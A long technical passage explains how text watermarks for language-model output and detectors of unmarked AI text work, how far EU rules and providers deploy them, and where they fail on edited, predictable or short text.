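Surrounding human text also dilutes the signal. If a user pastes 100 marked tokens into a message with 400 tokens of their own writing, the z of the whole message averages about 1.3, although the pasted passage alone would average 3. A detector can search for the passage by testing many overlapping windows, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) describe in *TextSeal2*, a paper on Meta's text watermark. But searching windows of 50 tokens and up takes about 40 tests, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% then means raising the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.5, so the detector would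 usually still miss the passage. With a record of the paste event, the detector could test those 100 tokens directly.

Some watermarks have no simple formula for the false-positive rate. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes an online detector that compares a text's score with the scores from 100 random permutations. That many permutations is enough for a false-positive threshold of 1% but far too few for 0.001%.

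### Watermarks that leave the probabilities alone

The green list changes what the model writes. For example, if the model is choosing between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%, setting δ = 1 and making half the vocabulary green raises the rarer word's probability to 11.8%, averaged over all the ways to draw the lists. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the model's word choices more. In *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) call this trade-off fundamental to this kind of scheme.

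A watermark is distortion-free if, for every token *x*, the probability of *x* under the watermark, averaged over all possible keys, equals its probability *p*(*x*) in the original model.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed such a scheme in 2022. It is known as Gumbel-max sampling. The key and the last few tokens give each candidate a number *R* between 0 and 1, and the software picks the candidate with the largest value of

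*R*^(1/*p*).

Suppose "broken" gets an *R* of 0.4, "leaking" 0.9 and "faulty" 0.6. The formula gives 0.16, 0.70 and 0.08, so the letter continues with "leaking".

Choosing the word with the largest *R*^(1/*p*) preserves the model's probabilities. It is equivalent to choosing the winner of a race in which each word runs a random distance, −ln *R*, at speed *p*. Because −ln *R* follows an exponential distribution, each word's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. The speeds add up to 1, so each word's chance is *p*, and "leaking" wins 30% of the time over all keys.

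Winning tokens tend to have a high *R*. The detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − *R*), which averages 1 in unmarked text. The token "leaking" scores 2.3. The detector adds up the scores and works out how often unmarked text of the same length would reach that total. In an illustration from Sander and colleagues, ten scored tokens from a sentence about a sleeping cat total 23.9. Ten tokens of unmarked text would average 10 and would reach 23.9 less than once in 2,000 times.

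In plain Gumbel-max sampling, the key determines every choice, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, even when a user wants another version. TextSeal, Meta's earlier scheme, restores variety by choosing between two keys with equal probability for each token. Its detector has no record of which key was used, so it averages the scores from both. This halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. Because z grows with √*T*, the detector needs about twice as much text to reach the same z.

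TextSeal2 merges the two keys into one and mixes in fresh random noise instead. Its provider can also publish one of the keys. At one setting, outsiders with only the public key could detect the watermark in 27% of 100-token answers and 67% of 200-token ones. Without a published key, the shop that received Ana's complaint could check it for OpenAI's watermark only if OpenAI ran the test or gave the shop a detector.

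A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's token probabilities when averaged over all keys, but a provider may use the same key for months. If the scheme uses only the key and the last three tokens, the same three tokens bias the next choice in the same direction every time. A large collection of outputs can therefore contain a regular pattern, and a model trained on it may learn that pattern, an effect called radioactivity.

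### Choosing words by tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text adds variety with a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated*.

In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidate words from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every word a 0 or a 1 for each round. The candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the last round goes into the text.

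One round changes the probability of a word *x* from *p*(*x*) to

*p*(*x*) × (1 + *b*(*x*) − *S*),

where *b*(*x*) is the word's 0 or 1 and *S* is the total probability of all the words with a 1. If "leaking" has a 1 and the other two words have a 0, then *S* is 0.3 and the probability of "leaking" rises to 0.3 × 1.7 = 51%. Under another key it could fall. On average *b*(*x*) and *S* are both one half, so they cancel out and the scheme is distortion-free. The formula also saves work. A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates, but the software can simply apply the formula 30 times.

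For each token, the detector looks up the 0s and 1s that the key assigned to it. Tokens that won selection during generation have more 1s than chance would give, so an unusually high average of these values across the text reveals the watermark.

### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The scheme lets the developer set how much of the model's randomness the key can replace. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures this randomness. It is zero when only one word is possible and grows as the choice becomes more open. For the three words in the boiler example, it is 1.03.

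*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the mechanism that Li and colleagues designed for OpenAI. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random numbers, with one row per block and a fixed number of columns. It then spreads the model's probability over the table so that each row keeps its block's total probability and every column receives an equal share. Within those limits, it puts as much probability as it can on cells with high random numbers, until the link between column and block uses up a fraction β of the entropy.

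The key also selects a column at random. The software draws a block from that column, then draws a word from that block according to the model's original probabilities. Both draws use fresh randomness, so a repeated prompt can still get a new answer.

Here is a tiny version with two blocks and two columns. Block A contains "broken", and block B contains "leaking" and "faulty", so each block has a probability of 50%. Suppose the random numbers favour A in column 1 and B in column 2, and β is 19%. The best table the budget allows is then:

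| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block A: "broken" | 40% | 10% |
| Block B: "leaking", "faulty" | 10% | 40% |

If the key selects column 2, the software chooses block B with 80% probability, which makes "leaking" 48% likely, "faulty" 32% and "broken" 20%. Column 1 would make "broken" 80% likely. Both columns are equally probable, so the probabilities average out to the original 50% for "broken", 30% for "leaking" and 20% for "faulty". With a bigger budget, the column would fully determine the block, which would make the watermark stronger and the answers more alike.

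The detector rebuilds the table, finds the random number where the chosen word's block meets the selected column, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. It then computes the same sum of −ln(1 − value) as in Gumbel-max sampling. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that, in OpenAI's tests on psychology questions, the detector identified about 80% of 200-token answers and 95% of 400-token ones at a 1% false-positive rate.

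Sander and colleagues compared several schemes at the same level of variety and a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-Text and their reconstruction of textGrain, whose code isn't public, each detected 89% of 200-token answers, and TextSeal2 detected 91%.

The gap widened with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a chatbot. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model keeps the beginning of the draft and replaces the first token it rejects. Drawing the replacements with a second key preserves the speed but splits the watermark between two keys. With two keys, the detection rate fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, while TextSeal2, designed for this problem, reached 89%. textGrain's own method for speculative decoding reached 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta was testing its own product, and its competitors may use different settings.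 Still, a detection rate measured without speculative decoding could be too high for a product that uses it.

### Predictable text

No scheme can hide much of a watermark in a sentence that has only one sensible ending. If the model gives "Paris" a 99% probability after "The capital of France is", a green list with δ = 1 can raise the combined probability of all other words from 1% to at most 2.7%. In a SynthID-Text tournament, both candidates would be "Paris" in 98% of first-round matches. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* already warned about such text, and *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) names code as a particularly hard case. Code leaves little room for a watermark because the programming language often dictates the next symbol, and calculations have the same problem because each has only one correct result.

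Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TTMARK*, proved a limit for distortion-free watermarks. On average, a token can add no more than

Σ √(*p*(1 − *p*))

to the detector's score, where the sum runs over all the possible tokens and the score is in standard deviations. For two equally likely words the limit is 1, and for a 99% and a 1% word it is about 0.2. Even a watermark that reached the limit would need about 460 tokens of the second kind to pass the 0.001% threshold on average, compared with fewer than 20 of the first.

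Real tests show the same pattern. With speculative decoding and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, TextSeal2 detected 89% of everyday explanations at 200 tokens, but only 41% of answers to competition maths problems at 2,048 tokens. On short programming tasks without speculative decoding, it detected 55% of answers at 256 tokens, compared with 50% for SynthID-Text and 46% for the reconstructed textGrain.

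In theory, predictable text hinders detection more for textGrain than for Gumbel-max sampling. Suppose the chance of anything but the most likely token falls from 10% to 1%. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's results imply that the best possible detector then needs roughly 10 times as much text for Gumbel-max but 100 times as much for textGrain with a fixed number of columns. The proof concerns very long texts, and Gumbel-max loses most of this advantage if its detector just adds up the scores.

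*TTMARK* offers a way to get more signal from the same text by watermarking tokens in pairs. Suppose each token has entropy *h* and adds an amount proportional to *h* to the score. Over *T* tokens, the total in standard deviations is proportional to √*T* × *h*. Pairing leaves only *T*/2 items, each with entropy 2*h*, and the total becomes

√(*T*/2) × 2*h* = √2 × √*T* × *h*.

That is the same gain as from doubling the length of the text. Pairing raised SynthID-Text's detection rate from 50.3% to 73.2% on web text continued by a small Llama model, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Without pairing, SynthID-Text reached 71.8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pairing requires extra computation, because the software needs the probabilities of the second token after every candidate for the first. Inserting a single word also shifts all the later pairs, so the detector has to search for the right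 alignment.

Because watermarks are weak on predictable text, they can help a training pipeline avoid mistaking well-known human writing for a model's. When a model recites the Gettysburg Address, it has almost no freedom in its choice of words, so it leaves almost no watermark. A search of output records could attribute Lincoln's words to the model, but a watermark detector probably wouldn't. The drawback is that short facts and standard lines of code will usually pass as unmarked even when a model wrote them.

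### Why a determined attacker can remove any watermark

Most of these schemes score each token based on the few before it. With a three-token context, changing one token affects its own score and those of the next three. Ordinary editing therefore weakens a watermark gradually, and a full paraphrase by another model usually removes it.

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better design could prevent this. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the text noticeably worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can check whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can turn any good answer into practically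 any other.

An attacker can remove the watermark without the key or any knowledge of the scheme. The attacker replaces a phrase in the marked letter, keeps the change if the letter is still good, and repeats this many times. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good letters these changes can reach, regardless of the starting text. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag a large share of all good letters, including unmarked ones, so its false-positive rate would be too high for the detector to be useful.

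The second assumption is more debatable. Small changes may not connect every good answer to every other, for instance when a problem has two quite different proofs. However, attackers may not need the theorem to hold in full, since the researchers removed several existing watermarks using ordinary language models to check and rewrite the text.

The result does not rule out weaker watermarks, which survive a limited set of changes, such as a few replaced words. It also does not rule out detecting text that nobody has tried to disguise, which probably includes most replies that users paste back. But the operator of a promotional bot may have a reason to run the attack, which would remove the mark from text that is still machine-written.

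## Which AI text carries a watermark today, and how much survives editing

Whether a pasted passage carries a watermark depends on which model wrote it, when, and sometimes in which country. As of December 2026, Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, Google uses a watermark in Gemini, and OpenAI has announced one for ChatGPT users in the EU. Models that people run on their own computers may not have one. Most companies that train on user messages can't test for these watermarks because the providers restrict access to their detectors.

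### The EU law behind the watermarks

Most of this watermarking is new and results from Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the article has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that providers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

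The rule has two exceptions that matter for a training stream. It doesn't cover AI that only helps with minor editing. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports an exception for very short text, and many chat messages are very short.

Many companies signed the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice on marking AI output in July 2026. The Next Web counts 82 organisations that signed the part for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A signature doesn't show which products already mark their text. Neither does a published method such as TextSeal2, from Meta's researchers, because a company can publish a method without using it in its chatbot. The French developer Mistral has to follow the EU law behind the code, but that doesn't show whether a given reply from its models carries a mark.

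### Coverage by provider

Anthropic has documented its watermark coverage in the most detail. It lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including some from before August 2026. The watermark applies when people use these models in Anthropic's apps, in Claude Code, through its API, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting, which all affect how often the model picks less likely words. Software that calls a model through the API can easily change these settings, so a bot that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may leave no reliable watermark. People who use the same model in the app normally get the default settings.

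Claude text from before Anthropic introduced the watermark has no mark either, so if Anthropic ran its detector over messages stored in 2025, every flag would be a false alarm. Anthropic could use such messages to measure the detector's false-positive rate on real chats.

OpenAI's coverage is narrower. Its watermark, textGrain, is on by default only in the EU, for eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. API customers anywhere can switch it on for selected models. In October, OpenAI planned to introduce textGrain over the following weeks, but TIMEWELL (2026), a company column updated on 6 November, could not confirm that it had reached users.

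Where watermarking varies by country, it depends on where the user generated the text. If a user in Boston emails a ChatGPT reply to a colleague in Berlin, who pastes it into another chat, the reply has no watermark unless someone switched it on through the API. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). It is still looking at other approaches, so its coverage could shrink.

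Google has integrated its SynthID watermarking into the systems that run Gemini, according to InfoQ (2026). In July it announced that it would sign the EU AI Act Code of Practice, but the announcement doesn't specify which Gemini products mark their text (Massin, 2026).

### Models that people run themselves

A text watermark normally comes from the software that samples each word, not from the model's weights. Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain report, makes this point in an interview with China Science Daily (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). textGrain changes only the sampling step and doesn't depend on the model's training.

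A company that offers a model as a service controls both the weights and the sampling software. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, runs their own sampling software and can leave the watermark out. Google has released code that adds a SynthID watermark to text from models run with Hugging Face's software, and OpenAI plans to make textGrain open source, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use either one.

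The operator of a promotional bot has little reason to watermark its text. This is a serious gap, because such a bot can do more lasting harm than the model's own unselected output, which watermarks are best at catching.

### How editing weakens the signal

OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. In its own tests, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector missed about a fifth of unedited 200-token answers and a twentieth of 400-token ones.

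In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%, Desmarais reports. The detector also does much worse on predictable text such as mathematics and recipes, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*.

A few synonyms can weaken a watermark a lot because each replaced token affects several scores. Suppose each score depends on a token and the two before it, so it survives only if all three are unchanged. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 73% of the scores survive (0.9³). If they replace 25%, about 42% survive (0.75³).

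The test statistic z has to reach 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1%. If z varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate of 92% means that the average is about 3.7. The edits reduce it to

3.7 × 0.73 = 2.7 and 3.7 × 0.42 = 1.6.

At those averages, the detector would find 65% and 23% of the passages, close to the 66% and 17% that OpenAI measured. (The two-token context is a guess that happens to fit, and OpenAI's actual setting may differ.)

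These rates also affect how far a developer can trust a flag. Imagine that OpenAI tests 1,000 passages that users pasted into ChatGPT, each about 400 tokens long. AI wrote 100 of them, but only 20 carry OpenAI's watermark, because the other 80 came from other companies' models or from ChatGPT outside the EU. With these invented numbers, the results would be:

| Words replaced | Marked passages flagged | Unmarked passages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
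|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 65% |
| 10% | 13 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 57% |
| 25% | 3 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 26% |

Even if no one edited the text, a third of the flags would be wrong, and the detector would miss about four-fifths of the AI-written passages. OpenAI could raise the threshold until only one unmarked passage in 1,000 triggered a flag. By the same rough calculation, the detector would still find 74% of the unedited passages, or 15 of the 20, with about one false flag. But it would find only 36% of passages with a tenth of their words replaced. I think the stricter setting would be better for a training filter, since users who paste a reply back often don't edit it.

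The published rates may not hold in other languages. Li told 樊 that settings tuned on English can't simply be reused for Chinese, which differs in vocabulary and in how predictable its words are. Anthropic gives no detection rates for Claude, but it expects the watermark to survive light editing in most cases, though not a complete rewrite.

### Who can run the detectors

A provider can test its training stream for its own watermark, even after it has deleted its output records. If it still has those records, searching them works better for short passages, which contain too little of the watermark for the test to detect.

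The provider can't use its key to detect text from other providers' AIs. Anthropic points out that another AI would have a different key and perhaps a different method. As a result, watermarking currently has little of the interoperability that the law calls for.

Outsiders have to apply to use the detectors. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and universities, and EU civil society groups. Some companies can also use it to check their own Claude output if the law requires them to. OpenAI is at first giving access only to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because of its detector's limitations.

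The shop that received Ana's complaint fits neither description. If its support chatbot runs on Claude, the shop might get access to check that chatbot's writing, but that wouldn't help with a complaint that ChatGPT wrote.

A positive result also reveals little about the text's history. According to InfoQ, Claude's watermark doesn't encode the customer, the prompt or the conversation. This protects users, but Anthropic couldn't tell from the watermark whether a passage came from an ordinary chat or from a chatbot instructed to promote a product, a difference that could matter for subliminal learning.

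Two research designs, DHMark and ByteMark, could make detection more widely available. DHMark uses public-key detection, in which the key for checking a text differs from the secret key for marking it, so a provider could publish the checking key without letting others forge its watermark. The green-list scheme uses the same key for marking and checking, so anyone who can run the detector can also fill a human text with green words. But with public detection, a bot's operator could reword a message until it tested negative.

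ByteMark can be detected without the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Most detectors have to split a text exactly as the model did. If one tokenizer divides "unwatermarked" into three pieces and another into four, the numbers computed from the key no longer match. A detector without this requirement would be easier for a shop to run on text from many providers. Neither design helps the shop until providers adopt it.

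### Objections and replies

Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) criticises Anthropic for letting a hidden watermark influence Claude's choice of words, and for announcing the watermark without explaining how it would work. A short description could have prevented two days of speculation about invisible characters.

 Anthropic published its explanation on 14 August.

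Anthropic says the model already used a random number to choose between equally suitable words, and the watermark changes only where that number comes from. It compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. It also cites Google DeepMind's test on part of Gemini's traffic, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. These results make a large loss of quality unlikely, but they won't satisfy someone who objects to any hidden influence on the wording.

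Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI signature after Claude cleans it up. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves few words for the watermark to attach to, but accepts that a translation carries the full mark. CREATe, a copyright research centre, argues that watermarks of this kind will flag both too much and too little, and Anthropic largely concedes this in its list of limitations.

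Google signed the Code despite its reservations. Massin argues that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse the people they are meant to help, and that the rules add complexity while the technology is still developing.

Developers also fear losing customers. In an April 2023 survey by OpenAI, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2024). In the same survey, 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations. Willison concluded that watermarking put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to another model.

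The EU law weakens the first part of that argument by placing the same duty on every provider in its market. The second part still holds because open-weight models remain available. If many users who dislike watermarks switch to those models, a growing share of machine-written text in training streams will carry no watermark, even if every large provider complies.

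## Detecting machine-written text that carries no mark

The shop that received Ana's complaint can't search ChatGPT's output records, and OpenAI doesn't let it use the watermark detector, so it has only the words to go on. A text detector estimates from the words alone whether a model wrote them, so it also works on unwatermarked text from open-weight models. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, suggests using such detectors to complement watermarks and signed metadata.

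Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

Language models use likely words more often than people do. The simplest test, which *Beemo* (2024) describes, runs a text through a reference model, averages the log probabilities of its tokens and flags the text if the average is high. A tenant's message that the boiler is "knackered" scores lower than a model's message that it is "broken".

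People also write predictable text, so tests that treat predictability as a sign of machine writing can mistake human work for a model's. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that such tests fail on the Declaration of Independence because language models have seen it in training.

DetectGPT, introduced in 2023, compares a text with altered copies of itself. A second model makes perhaps 100 copies, changing a few words at a time, and the detector subtracts the copies' average log probability from the original's. Text written by a model tends to be near a local peak in that model's probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, while changes to human text may raise or lower the probability. The method works best when the probabilities come from the model that wrote the text, but the detector's user rarely knows which model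 that was.

Someone running a detector rarely knows the prompt that produced the text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable to anyone who has seen the request, but without it the combination looks so odd that a simple test classifies the text as human. A company that receives pasted text usually can't see the prompt either, because it is in someone else's chat.

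Their detector, Binoculars, divides the text's surprise by the surprise one would expect from a model at the same points:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL.

The numerator is the log of the perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability a model assigns to each token. For the denominator, two similar models each assign probabilities, *p*₁ and *p*₂, to every possible next token. At each position, the detector computes −Σ *p*₁ ln *p*₂, the average value of −ln *p*₂ if the next token were drawn from the first model's probabilities. It then averages this quantity over all positions.

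After "The boiler has been", suppose both models give "broken" a probability of 50%, "leaking" 30% and "faulty" 20%. If every position is like this one, the denominator is 1.03. A writer who chooses words in these proportions also has an average surprise of 1.03, so B is 1. A writer who always chooses the most likely word has a B of 0.67. A writer who follows the proportions but, one time in 20, picks a word with a probability of about 1% has a B of about 1.17. An unusual topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect on B largely cancels out. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901 for human writing.

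Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. In a later study, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts. Binoculars and three other public detectors missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. Rewrites keep a person's content, which may make them harder to detect than text a model composed from scratch.

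The choice of threshold matters as much as the score. *Who Writes What* (2025) cites results from the RAID benchmark in which Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, wrongly flagged 47% of human texts at one threshold and 1.7% at another. A developer therefore has to set the threshold using text that it knows people wrote and that resembles the text it will check. A shop may have support emails from 2019, but a chatbot company has no chats from before its chatbot existed. The company could use messages recorded as typed, although people will have retyped a few of those from AI text.

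### Training a classifier on its mistakes

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network trained on pairs of human and machine texts. Emi and Spero, who work for the company that makes it, started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each one they used in training, they had a language model generate a "mirror" with the same topic and length. For an 80-word, three-star review of a café, for example, they would prompt the model for a three-star review of that café in about 80 words. Without this matching, the classifier might learn to tell the texts apart by topic rather than by style.

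Beyond about 40,000 human texts and 40,000 mirrors, adding random examples barely helped, because most were too easy. Emi and Spero then used hard-negative mining. They ran the first version of the classifier over the large pool of human documents, collected the ones it mistook for AI, and had a language model write a mirror of each. They added these documents and their mirrors to the training set, trained a new version, and repeated the process until it stopped helping.

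The first version of the detector wrongly flagged 1.81% of human reviews, so a random sample of 10,000 of them would contain only about 180 of its mistakes. Mining for mistakes could supply up to 10,000 in a single round. Across all kinds of text, the false-positive rate on documents kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

These are the company's own figures. The method also needs a large supply of the right kind of text. When the training data contained no email, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8% of a collection of emails from the energy company Enron as machine-written. Elsewhere the report gives a rate of zero for email, without explaining the difference. Chat messages weren't among the ten kinds of text in the 2024 training pool.

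Developers may no longer need a specialized classifier to detect unmarked AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a specialized classifier, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate at judging who wrote the prose, compared with 55% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

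The same ability threatens privacy. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, using only the text. A company that strips user IDs from its chats could undo part of that protection by sending the chats to such a model for checking.

### How detectors perform on longer texts

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open one. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, CVs and reviews, and had four models write matching versions. Their main results use thresholds tuned on the test passages, which overstates the detectors' accuracy, but they also report results at fixed thresholds.

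At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages as AI and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of AI passages. OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% of human passages but missed up to 37% of one model's texts. The open detector flagged 95% of human passages.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the commercial detectors as they stood in June 2026 on newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a short, plain prompt, hardly any AI text escaped. When the models first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram on their rewritten abstracts. The results for Pangram are:

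| Test | AI texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Matched passages, averaging about 80 to 1,040 words by genre | 0 of 1,992 | 97–99% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompt | About 500 words | 0 of 495 | 100% |
| Epoch AI, imitated style | About 500 words | 0 of 495 | 90% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewritten abstracts, up to about 250 words | 1 of 5,000 | 20–94%, by model version |
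| Desai and colleagues | Documents averaging 751 words | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |

The last test is not fully independent, because one of its authors works for Pangram.

Zero errors among 495 passages could still mean a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%. The larger tests suggest a much lower rate for the kinds of text they cover.

The share of AI text that Pangram caught varied far more. Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno both tested version 3.3.2, which caught every plainly prompted text in one test but only a fifth of one model's rewrites in the other. In a training stream, a Pangram flag on a long passage is therefore good evidence of AI writing, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of human writing.

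Humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text to avoid detection, widen this gap. Jabarian and Imas found that one humanizer made GPTZero miss around half or more of the AI texts in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after a humanizer had altered them.

Testing a detector on old human texts may also understate its false positives. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged no abstracts from 2013–2015, but 14.9% and 8.9% of those from 2023–2025. Many of the newer abstracts may have been written with AI, so these flags aren't confirmed errors. But people have also picked up words that models favour, as Yakura and colleagues found in podcasts. A detector tested on writing from 2015 could make more mistakes with people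 who now use those words.

### Short messages

Jabarian and Imas tested passages of fewer than 50 words separately. Pangram's false-positive rate was zero for blogs and news, but 1.9% for Amazon reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews. It missed at most 7% of AI passages in most categories and up to 22% in news. GPTZero missed up to 44% of the news passages. The news figures are uncertain because the sample was so small that 22% probably means two passages out of nine. OriginalityAI did not score some of the passages because they were too short.

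The boiler example shows why length matters. If a person uses an unusual word one time in 20, a 12-word message has a 54% chance of containing none (0.95¹²), which leaves the detector nothing to distinguish it from a model's text. For a 200-word letter, the chance is about 0.004%.

None of these evaluations used prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. The short reviews are probably the closest material, but reviewers write in full sentences for other customers. A chat user may type "shorter pls", which is easy to recognise as human, or "Book a table for two at eight", which a delegated agent could also have written. Even a 2% false-positive rate would be a serious problem if it applied to most of a stream.

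### What many messages from one account add

Because models learn to imitate human text, their output might eventually become impossible to detect. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) derives a limit on detection from the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text. For any set of possible texts, such as all messages containing "please", there is a probability that a machine's text belongs to the set and a probability that a person's does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if machines and people produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

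The texts that a detector flags also form a set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. A ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, and 0.5 means guessing. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey, gives the resulting limit as

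area ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, the area under a detector's ROC curve can't exceed 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can then catch at most 21% of machine texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text was shrinking as models improved. For long texts, current results are still far from the point where detection fails, since catching 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives is possible only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. The limit is likely to matter much more for a short text such as a request to book a table, which people and models have few ways to word differently.

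Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can use many texts from the same source. They proved that if human and machine texts differ at all in distribution, even slightly, the total variation distance (TV) between a collection of human texts and a collection of machine texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

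Suppose 60% of a bot's messages and 40% of people's messages open with a greeting, and nothing else separates them. A single greeting is weak evidence that an account is a bot. But if the shop flags every account that has opened more than 50 of its 100 messages with a greeting, it catches 97% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of people. This test would fail if the bot split its messages over 100 accounts, or if the account IDs were removed before the test was run.

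Combining detector results badly across a person's messages produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that false-positive rates rose when the results for several essays were combined for each applicant. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each human-written message, about 63% of people who write 100 messages will be flagged at least once. The shop should instead add up the scores for all of a sender's messages and compare the total with what it would expect if a person had written them.

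Even then, real customers aren't random draws from one human population. A customer who greets the chatbot in 60% of her messages will look more and more like a bot as she sends more. And when a person shares an account with an AI agent, the total may show that AI wrote some of the messages, but not which ones.

### Writers using a second language

A consistent personal style is especially worrying when a whole group shares it. According to Hans and colleagues, a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays written by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English test. A smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences make text more predictable, and likelihood tests identify machine text by its predictability.

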